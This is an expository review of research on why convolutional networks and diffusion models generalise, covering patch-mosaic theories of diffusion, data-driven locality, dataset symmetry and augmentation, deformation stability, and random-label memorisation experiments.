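Each training image, shrunk by the factor $\sqrt{a}$, pulls $x$ towards itself, and the nearest ones have the largest weights. Suppose that images have a single pixel, the training images are 0 and 1, and $x$ is 0.6. If we ignore the shrinkage, the weight on 1 is about 2.7 times the weight on 0 when the noise variance is 0.1, and about 22,000 times when the variance has fallen to 0.01. As $x$ moves towards 1, the weight on 1 grows further, so generation ends on a training image.

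Real diffusion models usually produce new images, so they must miss this optimum. They must do so in a way that still makes their outputs look like photographs and not like noise. Kamb and Ganguli propose that a convolutional network's design prevents it from computing the ideal score.

### The best score that each constraint allows

Kamb and Ganguli derived the score with the least squared error under equivariance, under locality, and under both.

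With equivariance alone, the formula stays the same, but the sum runs over every shifted copy of every training image. An unconstrained network trained with complete data augmentation would have the same optimum. The model still reproduces training images, although they can appear in new positions.

With locality alone, each pixel $p$ has its own weights, which depend only on a patch $\Omega_p$ around it:

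$$w_i^p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\big\|x_{\Omega_p}-\sqrt{a}\,u_{i,\Omega_p}\big\|^2/2(1-a)\Big).$$

These weights depend on how closely the patch matches the patch at the same position in each training image. Distant pixels can therefore be copied from different training images, so a generated face might combine one person's eye with another's mouth.

With both constraints, the score at a pixel can't depend on the pixel's position, so the sum includes training patches from all positions. A feature from the left of one training image can then appear on the right of the output.

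If generation under the locality constraint converges, each pixel ends up with the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting image a *patch mosaic*. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, also from 2025, independently reproduces the behaviour of trained networks by combining local patches, but does not use equivariance.

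The table counts the possible outputs on the ring of six black or white pixels, with patches three pixels wide.

| Constraint | Trained on (0,0,0,1,1,1) only | Trained on all-black and all-white |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Equivariance | 6 | 2 |
| Locality | 1 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

The 20 outputs are the rings in which every pixel matches at least one neighbour. With a single training image, locality alone produces nothing new, because each pixel has only one patch to copy. With the two uniform images, Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, equivariance adds nothing, because a shift doesn't change them. The number of mosaics grows exponentially with image size. If the ring has 20 pixels and the training image in the first column is half black and half white, each 20 in the table becomes 15,126.

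### Predictions tested image by image

Kamb and Ganguli compared these formulas with two kinds of trained convolutional network. In the ResNet, each output pixel could depend on a patch of at most 17×17 pixels. The UNet, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it, could in principle use the whole image. The datasets were MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing images), CIFAR-10, and CelebA (celebrity faces, reduced to 32×32 pixels). For each network, they ran the network and the formulas on the same 100 noise inputs and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel.

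The table gives the median $r^2$, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for a perfect match. The last column is a baseline that uses the ideal score, so it always produces a training image.

| Network | Dataset | Locality and equivariance | Locality only | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
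| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| UNet | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| UNet | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| UNet | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| UNet with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The baseline is far above zero, so a high $r^2$ means less on FashionMNIST than on CIFAR-10. Even so, the better of the two patch formulas beat the baseline on at least 92% of the images for every network in the table.

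Most of the improvement comes from locality. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, locality raises the match from 0.42 to 0.90, and equivariance adds another 0.05. Neyshabur's classifiers showed a similar imbalance on the same dataset. The order of adding the constraints is less of a concern here, because equivariance alone could produce only shifted training images.

The predictions depend on one fitted quantity, the width of the patch at each step of generation. Kamb and Ganguli tried a range of widths on separate inputs and chose the ones that best matched the network's estimates. The widths start large and shrink to 3×3. The same widths apply to every image, so fitting them can't by itself explain why the formula predicts each image correctly. But Kamb and Ganguli couldn't predict the widths in advance, so an important part of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. The match also weakened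 when the networks generated images in 20 steps instead of 150, for reasons they don't know. The ResNet's median on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.95 to 0.90.

On CelebA, the purely local formula predicted the UNet's output better than the equivariant one did. The photographs are aligned, so eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places, and a network can use information about a pixel's position. The UNet's receptive field extends to the zero padding at the edges, which reveals position, while the ResNet's receptive field for a central pixel doesn't reach that far. The UNet also produced better-structured faces. Exact equivariance was a drawback on MNIST too, where a ResNet with wrap-around padding produced textures more often than recognisable digits. In both datasets, features tend to appear in particular positions, so the symmetry didn't match the data.

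### Why the same mechanism produces extra limbs

Patch mixing can produce new images because distant parts of an image can copy different sources. For the same reason, the parts don't always fit together. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula predicted these errors in the same images.

Towards the end of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the score in one part of the picture can't depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. For a simpler example on the ring, suppose the only training image is (0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1), which has one white block. With three-pixel patches and both constraints, the model can also produce (1,1,0,0,1,1,0,0), which has two, because it compares only patches and every patch in this output occurs in the training image.

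Distant parts of an image can still influence each other over many steps. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) uses locality and equivariance to predict how the resulting correlations grow. But the patches are already small by the time fine details form, so the generator has little opportunity to correct an error such as a third leg.

Attention lets a network directly compare distant parts of an image. Kamb and Ganguli tested a UNet with attention that another researcher had trained on CIFAR-10, reusing the patch widths they had fitted to the ResNet. The median match between predicted and generated images was 0.77, well above the baseline but below that of the purely convolutional networks. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background around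 it.

### A test with a fixed patch width

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to images whose pixels take one of $K$ separate values. Noise replaces some pixels with random values. The network's design limits it to a window of $w \times w$ pixels, so the window's width does not need to be fitted.

The optimal network again averages over training patches from all positions. The weight of each patch is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels on which it disagrees with the noisy patch. If $\alpha$ is the probability that noise leaves a pixel alone, then

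$$\beta = \log\!\left(1+\frac{\alpha K}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

With two pixel values and $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, each disagreement divides a patch's weight by 3.

Bechara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $K=8$. The network's most likely value for a pixel matched the formula's 92.2% of the time with a 3×3 window, 89.1% with a 5×5 window and 82.5% with a 7×7 window. The decline makes sense because there are about 134 million possible 3×3 patches but about $2\times10^{44}$ possible 7×7 patches. With large windows, most noisy patches are unlike anything in the training data, so the network has to interpolate, and it does so differently from the formula. More training images reduced the gap.

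The exact theory fails for *masked* diffusion, in which noise hides pixels instead of changing them. The optimal network uses only training patches that agree with every visible pixel, and the formula gives no answer if no patch does. Trained networks still make sensible predictions then. Bechara and colleagues matched these networks better by using the gentler weighting $e^{-\beta d}$ and fitting $\beta$. They suggest that the fitted value depends on the architecture and training, so locality and equivariance alone don't predict how these networks behave.

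### Does locality come from the network or from the data?

The architecture alone can't have determined the patch widths in Kamb and Ganguli's experiments. The ResNet could use patches of up to 17×17 pixels and the UNet could use the whole image, yet the ResNet's fitted width fell to 3×3. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training images.

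The analysis starts from the *Wiener filter*, the best linear denoiser. It splits an image into uncorrelated components and multiplies each by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the component's variance in the data and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two neighbouring pixels with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the components are the sum and the difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and their variances are 1.9 and 0.1.

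| Noise variance | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The neighbour helps to estimate the pixel when there is a lot of noise, but the pixel's own value is nearly enough when there is little. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would always be zero. The filter therefore has the same shrinking neighbourhoods as the trained networks, although it has no convolutional layers.

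Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly each input pixel affected a given output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a UNet and a diffusion transformer had similar patterns, close to the Wiener filter's, even though the transformer's attention can reach the whole image. On aligned faces, the patterns changed with position and weren't local. For example, a pixel near one eye could depend on the other eye.

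Another experiment changed the data while keeping the architecture fixed. A faint letter W in a random colour was added to every CIFAR-10 image, which made the pixels within the W vary together. A UNet trained on these images learned W-shaped dependencies at low noise levels. This is strong evidence that a UNet's locality is learned, because the same architecture learned a non-local pattern when the data contained one.

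Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the fitted square patches with regions calculated from the training data. On CIFAR-10, the resulting formula predicted a UNet's images with a mean $r^2$ of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the Wiener filter and 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's formula. Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored much higher in their own tests, but the two studies used different networks and sampling procedures. A second UNet trained from different starting weights predicted the first UNet's images with an $r^2$ of 0.85, so even the best formula misses much of what such networks have in common.

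Adding equivariance didn't improve the new formula. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests, it improved the predictions for the ResNet by 0.05 to 0.12 but made little difference for the UNet on three of the four datasets. Equivariance therefore seems to matter most when the network's receptive field is too small to determine a pixel's position.

Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture the locality already in the data. This goes too far for networks with small windows, which can't learn wider dependencies whatever the data contain. Also, the Wiener filter uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. A network that could use all the information in a finite training set would do better on the training objective by memorising the set, so something must still prevent this.

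### Stopping before the model memorises

One explanation is that training ends too soon for the network to memorise. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the training time needed to produce good images didn't depend on the number of training images, while the time before memorisation began increased in proportion to it.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained UNets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and found the same proportionality, with memorisation beginning after about eight times as many training steps when there were eight times as many images. With the much larger datasets used in practice, memorisation would begin long after training normally ends. Marion and Wu think this largely explains why practical models don't copy their training data.

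Marion and Wu's UNets produced near-copies of training images when training continued, so the built-in constraints of that design don't prevent memorisation. Larger models began to memorise sooner, but they produced better images before that point. Marion and Wu point out that training selects one of the functions that the architecture allows a network to compute. They didn't vary the architecture, so their experiments can't show how much it contributes to the quality of the new images.

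Early in training, even networks without built-in locality generate images that resemble patch mosaics. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, used a local patch formula to predict the images generated by UNets with attention and by diffusion transformers. The median $r^2$ peaked at about 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 epochs, then slowly declined. Built-in locality is therefore not necessary for this kind of generalisation.

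Hunt and colleagues also calculated when a patch formula starts to copy. Identifying one of 50,000 training images takes 15.6 bits of information. Under mild assumptions, and for large datasets, the formula memorises if a noisy patch provides more information than this about the clean image, and generalises if it provides less. When there is a lot of noise, each pixel provides information in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. With $n$ training images, the widest patch that avoids memorisation therefore has a width proportional to

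$$\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}.$$

This limit on patch width shrinks as generation removes the noise, and the best patch width for denoising new images is usually close to it. Going from 50,000 images to 5 million raises the limit by only 19%. The calculation gives a reason why small patches work well, but it assumes that each pixel has limited information and doesn't explain how training a transformer produces that limit. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't capture other biases from the architecture or the training process.

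## Are real datasets symmetric in the way that networks assume?

Real datasets often have symmetric labels, but their inputs are rarely spread evenly over the transformations. A cat in the corner of a photograph is still a cat, yet photographers usually put the cat in the middle. "The data are symmetric" can therefore mean two different things. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for an input $x$ and $p(x)$ is the input's probability, the two conditions are

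$$f(gx) = f(x) \;\;\text{(symmetry of the labels)}, \qquad p(gx) = p(x) \;\;\text{(symmetry of the distribution)}.$$

A transformation can preserve the labels without preserving the distribution of inputs, and the reverse is also possible. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs at every angle, with coffee mugs, which usually stand upright with the handle at the side. Rotation changes neither label, but only the baseballs have a symmetric distribution. The reverse occurs when the task is to tell whether a dot is in the left or right half of a ring and every position is equally likely, because rotation then preserves the distribution but can change the label.

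A handwritten digit such as 4 keeps its label when rotated, but nearly every 4 in MNIST is upright. Lawrence and colleagues say the same of even 6 and 9, since classifiers can still tell most of them apart by shape.

The proofs that averaging over a symmetry always reduces squared error assume both conditions. The second condition fails most severely under extrinsic equivariance, where the transformed inputs never occur.

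### Centred photographs and mirror images

Azulay and Weiss found that the objects in ImageNet have strongly biased positions and sizes, which they call photographer's bias. In one category of dog, almost every picture is a centred close-up of the face. The bias extends to test sets designed to be difficult. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who zoomed in on different parts of the images in two such sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Classifiers were most accurate on crops from the centre.

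Flipping training images left to right is a standard form of augmentation and rarely changes a label. But *Visual Chirality* (2020) shows that a network can learn to tell when a photograph has been flipped, using text, watches and the side of a shirt the buttons are on. JPEG compression and colour processing in cameras also leave traces that differ between an image and its reflection.

Photographer's bias makes position a useful clue for a network, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the sensitivity to shifts in working networks. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) tested object detectors on aerial images, where no photographer centres the objects. The detectors were somewhat more robust to shifts there than on ordinary photographs, but the difference was too small for the bias to be a major factor. Striding and aliasing are therefore likelier causes.

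### How an uneven distribution can make averaging harmful

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer depends only on $a$. Changing the sign of $b$ doesn't change the answer, so the labels are symmetric. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation $\rho$ above zero, the input distribution isn't symmetric, because the input $(1,1)$ is more likely than $(1,-1)$.

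Lawrence and colleagues derive the expected error of linear models in this situation. The table shows the error in excess of the noise, calculated from their formulas for 103 normally distributed examples with noise of variance 1.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Ordinary least-squares fit | Same fit, averaged after training | Fit trained on all transformed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
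| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.503 | 0.010 |

When $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. If the correct answer is $a$, the fit might be $0.3a + 0.7b$, which still predicts well. Averaging this fit over the sign of $b$ removes the second term and leaves $0.3a$, less than a third of the correct value. A model trained on both signs of $b$ instead learns from the start to rely on $a$ alone.

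Augmentation is no longer safe when the model has more weights than examples, as neural networks usually do. Lawrence and colleagues prove that training on transformed copies can then increase the error if invariant and non-invariant features are strongly correlated, because augmentation stops the model from using the information that a feature like $b$ carries about $a$.

### Telling original data from transformed data

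Lawrence and colleagues measure how asymmetric a distribution is by splitting a dataset in half, applying a random transformation to each input in one half, and training a small network to tell the halves apart. The test needs no labels. If the distribution is symmetric, the network can do no better than chance (50%) on new inputs.

For a finite group, even the best possible classifier can't reach 100% accuracy. With quarter turns, a quarter of the randomly rotated images are rotated by 0° and look exactly like originals. These make up one eighth of the classifier's data, so the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%. If the original images appeared in two of the four orientations equally often, it would be 75%.

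| Dataset | Transformation | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | quarter turns | 87.5% |
| ModelNet40, 3D models of objects | 3D rotations | 92.5% |
| QM9, small organic molecules | 3D rotations | 97.6% |
| QM7b, small organic molecules | 3D rotations | 89.9% |
| rMD17, simulated motion of aspirin | 3D rotations | 97.9% |
| rMD17, simulated motion of ethanol | 3D rotations | 79.8% |
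| OC20, molecules on catalyst surfaces | 3D rotations | 99.3% |
| Crystals written out as text | reordering the atoms | 95% |

Every benchmark was strongly asymmetric, and MNIST had the highest possible asymmetry score. MNIST digits share an orientation because people write them upright. The orientation of the QM9 molecules has no chemical significance and probably comes from the software that generated their shapes, which aligns molecules by default.

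With continuous rotations, a dataset could score nearly 100% even if every molecule had two standard poses, so a high score doesn't prove that each object has only one. Lawrence and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate how far they had turned each QM9 molecule. Its error was 13.5 degrees, which suggests that most of these molecules have something close to a single standard pose.

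### Whether augmentation hurts

One would expect augmentation to be useless or harmful on such data, since it trains the network on orientations missing from the test set. The next table compares three models on the original, unrotated test data. For molecules, it shows average errors, so lower is better. A dipole moment is an arrow that describes how unevenly a molecule's electric charge is spread.

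| Task | No augmentation | Random rotations in training | Equivariant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| QM9, length of dipole moment | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| QM9, heat capacity | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.110 |
| QM7b, dipole moment as an arrow | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

Lawrence and colleagues conclude that augmentation did substantial harm only on ModelNet40, where accuracy fell by 16 points with one architecture and 8 with another. The loss on MNIST was much smaller, but it doubled the error rate from 1.2% to 2.4%. They also mention earlier work in which shuffling the order of the atoms in text descriptions of crystals made a language model generate worse crystals, although that order has no physical meaning.

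An object's orientation helps predict its label more in ModelNet40 than in the QM9 molecules. Lawrence and colleagues used a small untrained network to assign an orientation to each input, then trained another network to predict the label from that orientation alone. On ModelNet40, this gave an accuracy of 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotations had removed the link between orientation and label. On three properties of the QM9 molecules, knowing the orientation reduced the error by only 2% to 5%.

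They then deliberately made orientation informative by rotating every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the same axis. The ordinary model's error fell from 0.100 to 0.037, slightly below the equivariant model's 0.041, which can't change when the molecules are rotated. This is good evidence that an invariance hurts performance when it discards information that helps predict the answer, as in the robot task with the cube and the triangle.

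### Why does equivariance help with molecules that never turn?

The orientation experiment explains why equivariance hurts on ModelNet40, but not why it helps on QM9, where the equivariant model's error on the length of the dipole moment was less than half the ordinary model's. If nearly every molecule in the training and test data has the same standard pose, a model should gain nothing from handling other poses correctly. Differences in architecture can't account for the whole effect, because random rotations also improved the ordinary model on several properties.

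Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from small parts of molecules. A molecule may always have the same pose while a group of atoms within it points in a different direction each time it occurs. They cut out fragments of QM9 molecules, each made up of an atom and the atoms bonded to it, and repeated the classifier test. The score fell from 97.6% to 67.6%, so the fragments have a much more symmetric distribution than whole molecules.

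Turning each molecule to a standard pose before processing it would not provide this benefit. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that with a single pose for the whole molecule, identical fragments still get different descriptions if they point in different directions. Giving each fragment its own frame of reference makes the descriptions agree. Many equivariant networks achieve something similar because their features depend on small neighbourhoods.

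This explanation for molecules parallels the example of the dog crossing the lawn. It is plausible but unproven. Small neighbourhoods in ModelNet40 were also nearly symmetric, with a score of 55.6% for groups of ten points, yet equivariance hurt performance there. Symmetry among the parts is evidently not enough to make equivariance helpful when the orientation of the whole object helps to identify it.

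### What varies in ImageNet

Even where labels are symmetric, the symmetry may have little to do with how images of the same class differ. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, looked for the transformations that account for these differences. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same class, transformed one photograph in each pair, and checked whether a trained network's features for the two became more similar. If photographs of dogs differ mainly in brightness, for example, brightening one should often bring its features closer to those of another.

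No transformation increased similarity consistently across all classes. The best one for each class increased it by 3.4% on average. In 78% of cases, this transformation changed the image's appearance, such as its colours, and in the other 22% it was a geometric change such as a shift or rotation. When Bouchacourt and colleagues allowed only geometric changes, leaving the image unchanged was best for 64% of classes. Rotation did well for velvet, wool and handkerchiefs, which have no natural way up.

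The method probably underestimates shifts. It compares images using the features of a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and if those features didn't change at all when an image was shifted, shifting it couldn't make it more similar to any other image. Bouchacourt and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network without augmentation, and confirmed that it wasn't fully invariant. But a direct measurement also suggests that position varies little. They located the main object in each training image and found that its centre stayed near the middle of the frame, while its size ranged from 31% to 74% of the image.

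Standard augmentation nevertheless relies mainly on shifts. The usual method for ImageNet crops a random part of each photograph and enlarges it, which changes both position and scale. Bouchacourt and colleagues separated these two changes.

| Augmentation of ResNet-18's training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Random scale, always centred | 67.8% |
| Random shift of up to 30% | 69.1% |
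| Random shift and random scale | 69.3% |
| Usual random crop | 70.1% |

Shifts alone provided about 86% of the improvement, although the network already had approximate shift symmetry. The test objects were mostly centred, so the shifts can't have helped by imitating how the test images vary. They may have helped because shifting a photograph also pushes some of its content out of the frame, so the network can't rely on always seeing the same details. Random crops also lowered accuracy on about 12% of classes, with the largest loss, 22 points, for cassette players.

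### Invariance from data and from architecture

Bouchacourt and colleagues also measured how much transforming an image changed a network's features, relative to the difference between two random images. They compared ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, before and after training.

| | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, equivariance to shifts | yes | no |
| Untrained, invariance to shifts | lower | higher |
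| Trained, invariance to shifts | high | slightly higher |

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and changes of appearance, and less invariant to rotation. Augmentation increased invariance to shifts only a little. The transformations to which the networks became more invariant were also more likely to be among the best five for a class in the similarity test. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data, and much less from architecture or augmentation.

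The evidence supports this for invariance in the final features, but the architecture may still contribute substantially to learning. ResNet-18 started out equivariant to shifts, which may have made the invariance easier to acquire, and the experiment didn't measure how many images each network needed. It also covered only two architectures, of very different sizes, and one dataset.

### Small deformations

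Two people's handwritten 5s don't differ by an exact shift. One has a longer top stroke, a rounder belly and a slight slant. A *diffeomorphism* describes such differences better. It moves each point of the image by its own small amount, so that nearby points move almost together and nothing tears or folds:

$$(\tau x)(s) = x\big(s - \tau(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is a position and $\tau(s)$ is the displacement there. If $\tau(s)$ is the same everywhere, the deformation is a shift. Small deformations don't form a group, because enough of them in a row make a large one, which could turn a 5 into a 6. A network that is exactly invariant to all small deformations is therefore also invariant to large ones.

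Bruna and Mallat had proposed that deep networks succeed because they learn to ignore small deformations. Matthieu Wyart's group tested the idea. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, deformed images with random smooth displacements of about one pixel. They compared the effect on a network's output with that of random noise $\eta$ of the same size:

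$$R_f = \frac{\langle \|f(\tau x)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\rangle}.$$

The angle brackets stand for a typical value over test images and random changes. An $R_f$ of 1 means that deformations change the network's output as much as noise does, and a small $R_f$ means that they change it much less.

Before training, $R_f$ was about 1 in every architecture. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks, provided that they had more than roughly 1,000 examples. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues found

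$$\text{test error} \approx 0.2\sqrt{R_f}.$$

An $R_f$ of 0.01 thus corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an $R_f$ of 0.25 to about 10%. The correlation between the two quantities was 0.97 on logarithmic scales. Sensitivity to deformations alone, without dividing by sensitivity to noise, predicted error much less well on CIFAR-10, though this was not true of every dataset.

| Dataset | Correlation of test error with sensitivity to deformations | Correlation of test error with $R_f$ |
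|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The well-known 0.97 is thus the strongest of five correlations. All five were measured across trained networks that also differ in depth, size and training, so a low $R_f$ could be a sign of a good network rather than the cause of its low error.

Dividing by sensitivity to noise helps because better networks tend to be *more* sensitive to noise. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) traces this to pooling. In any small region, a deformation is a shift combined with some stretching, rotation and shear. A network can become insensitive to the shift by averaging neighbouring positions, which it can learn to do without a pooling layer by making the weights within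 a filter nearly equal. It can become insensitive to the rest by combining channels whose filters are rotated or stretched copies of each other.

Tomasini and colleagues tested for both mechanisms by shuffling the connections between channels in trained networks, which leaves each filter intact but destroys any coordination between channels. The shuffled networks lost only part of their insensitivity to deformations, so both mechanisms contributed to it.

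Averaging would normally cancel noise as well, but the rectifier prevents it. Noise values of 1 and −1 average to 0, but the rectifier changes them to 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, and this error accumulates across layers. In a simplified task, replacing the rectifier with a function that treats positive and negative values alike largely removed the extra sensitivity to noise. A low $R_f$ may therefore partly reflect how much pooling a network has learned, with the sensitivity to noise as a by-product of that pooling.

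### What "matching the data" can mean

Labels in ImageNet hardly ever depend on where the object is, but most objects are near the middle of the image, so shift invariance matches the labels but not the distribution of images. An ordinary test therefore measures little of what a network gains from recognising objects elsewhere. Any benefit of shift invariance on such a test has to come from something else, such as recognising the parts of objects, which do appear in many positions.

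The statement can also refer to the invariances of a trained network, which follow the variation in the data fairly closely, but largely because the network learned them from that data. A theory of generalisation has to explain this kind of match, and also why some networks fail to learn it. In Petrini and colleagues' experiments, $R_f$ rose above 1 when they trained a dense network. LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets, although it shares weights across positions as its successors do.

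## Can built-in symmetry explain generalisation in a network that can memorise random labels?

Built-in symmetry can explain only part of why a convolutional network generalises. A network that classifies new photographs well can also learn a training set whose labels are random, so its design doesn't rule out solutions that fail on new images. Something must lead training to a solution that works on new images when the labels are real, and symmetry may contribute to that.

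### The random-label experiments

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (not the Zhang who added blurring) gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a label drawn at random from the ten classes. These labels have no connection to the images, so no network can be expected to beat 10% accuracy on new images. The team trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two dense networks, all without data augmentation or weight decay. When trained on the true labels, all four reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

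| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Dense, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Dense, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels across 1,000 classes. When trained on the true labels without explicit regularisation, the same design classified 59.8% of test images correctly. With regularisation it classified 77.8% correctly, and chance is 0.1%. Regularisation helps, but the network generalises to a large extent without it.

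The networks also fitted images of pure noise. They began to fit these sooner than random labels on photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

Networks that can fit random labels are a problem for explanations of generalisation based on capacity. These networks have nearly the highest capacity possible on their training sets, so capacity bounds put no useful limit on the gap between training and test error. Yet that gap is small when the labels are real.

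### Why symmetry leaves room for memorising

Neither convolutional network is exactly invariant to shifts, but both could still memorise random labels if they were.

An invariant classifier only has to give the same answer within each orbit. There are 1,024 ways to give yes-or-no labels to ten images from different orbits on the ring of six black or white pixels, and some invariant classifier produces each labelling. Invariance rules out a labelling only if two training images share an orbit and have different labels. With 256 brightness levels per colour, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32×32 colour images. Shifts group these into about $10^{7395}$ orbits, and the photographs in a training set hardly ever share one.

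A network of reasonable size can compute these classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can give any labels to $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. A small change to their proof makes the network exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, with no extra weights. Use one filter $a$ as wide as the image, $n$ feature maps with different thresholds $b_j$, and global average pooling:

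$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\sigma(a\cdot gx - b_j).$$

Let $M_i$ be the filter's largest response to any shifted copy of training image $i$. If the images lie in different orbits, almost any filter gives them different values of $M_i$. We can then number the images in increasing order of $M_i$ and choose each threshold $b_j$ so that $M_{j-1} \le b_j < M_j$. Feature map $j$ is then zero for all earlier images and has a positive average for image $j$. We can therefore choose the output weights one at a time, since $w_2$ corrects the answer for image 2 without changing the answer for image 1, and so on.

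For example, suppose the filter reads a single pixel and three images on the ring each have one bright pixel, with brightness 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The thresholds are 0, 1 and 2.

| Brightness | Average of map 1 | Average of map 2 | Average of map 3 | Output with weights 6, −18, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

With different weights, the networks could produce any other labels, wherever the bright pixels are. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) defines the *VC dimension across orbits* as the largest number of inputs, all from different orbits, that a class of models can label in every possible way. For the invariant networks above, this dimension is at least $n$.

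An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this argument. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a fixed random label but showed an Inception network a freshly transformed copy in every pass. With enough training, the network memorised the random labels across these transformations, reaching 99.93% accuracy on randomly cropped copies and 99.28% with flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees.

A larger symmetry group can go with more capacity, not less. *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (Petersen and Sepliarskaia, 2022) studies invariant classifiers with a fixed filter and only two adjustable numbers. For a group of size $N$, a suitable filter lets them produce every labelling of at least $\log_2 N - 2\log_2\log_2 N - 4$ inputs, a bound that grows without limit as $N$ increases. This doesn't contradict Elesedy and Zaidi's result that averaging never raises capacity,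 because their result concerns the models' numerical outputs before a threshold turns them into labels. The bound matters little for small images, since it is negative for the 1,024 shifts of a 32×32 image.

### Which of the perfect fits does training find?

The random-label experiment keeps the architecture and changes the labels. It shows that the architecture isn't enough for generalisation, but the architecture can still matter, and the first table is good evidence that it does. All four networks can memorise almost equally well, so capacity can't explain why Inception beats the dense networks by more than 33 points on true labels. The convolutional design must lead training to a better solution among the many that fit the training data.

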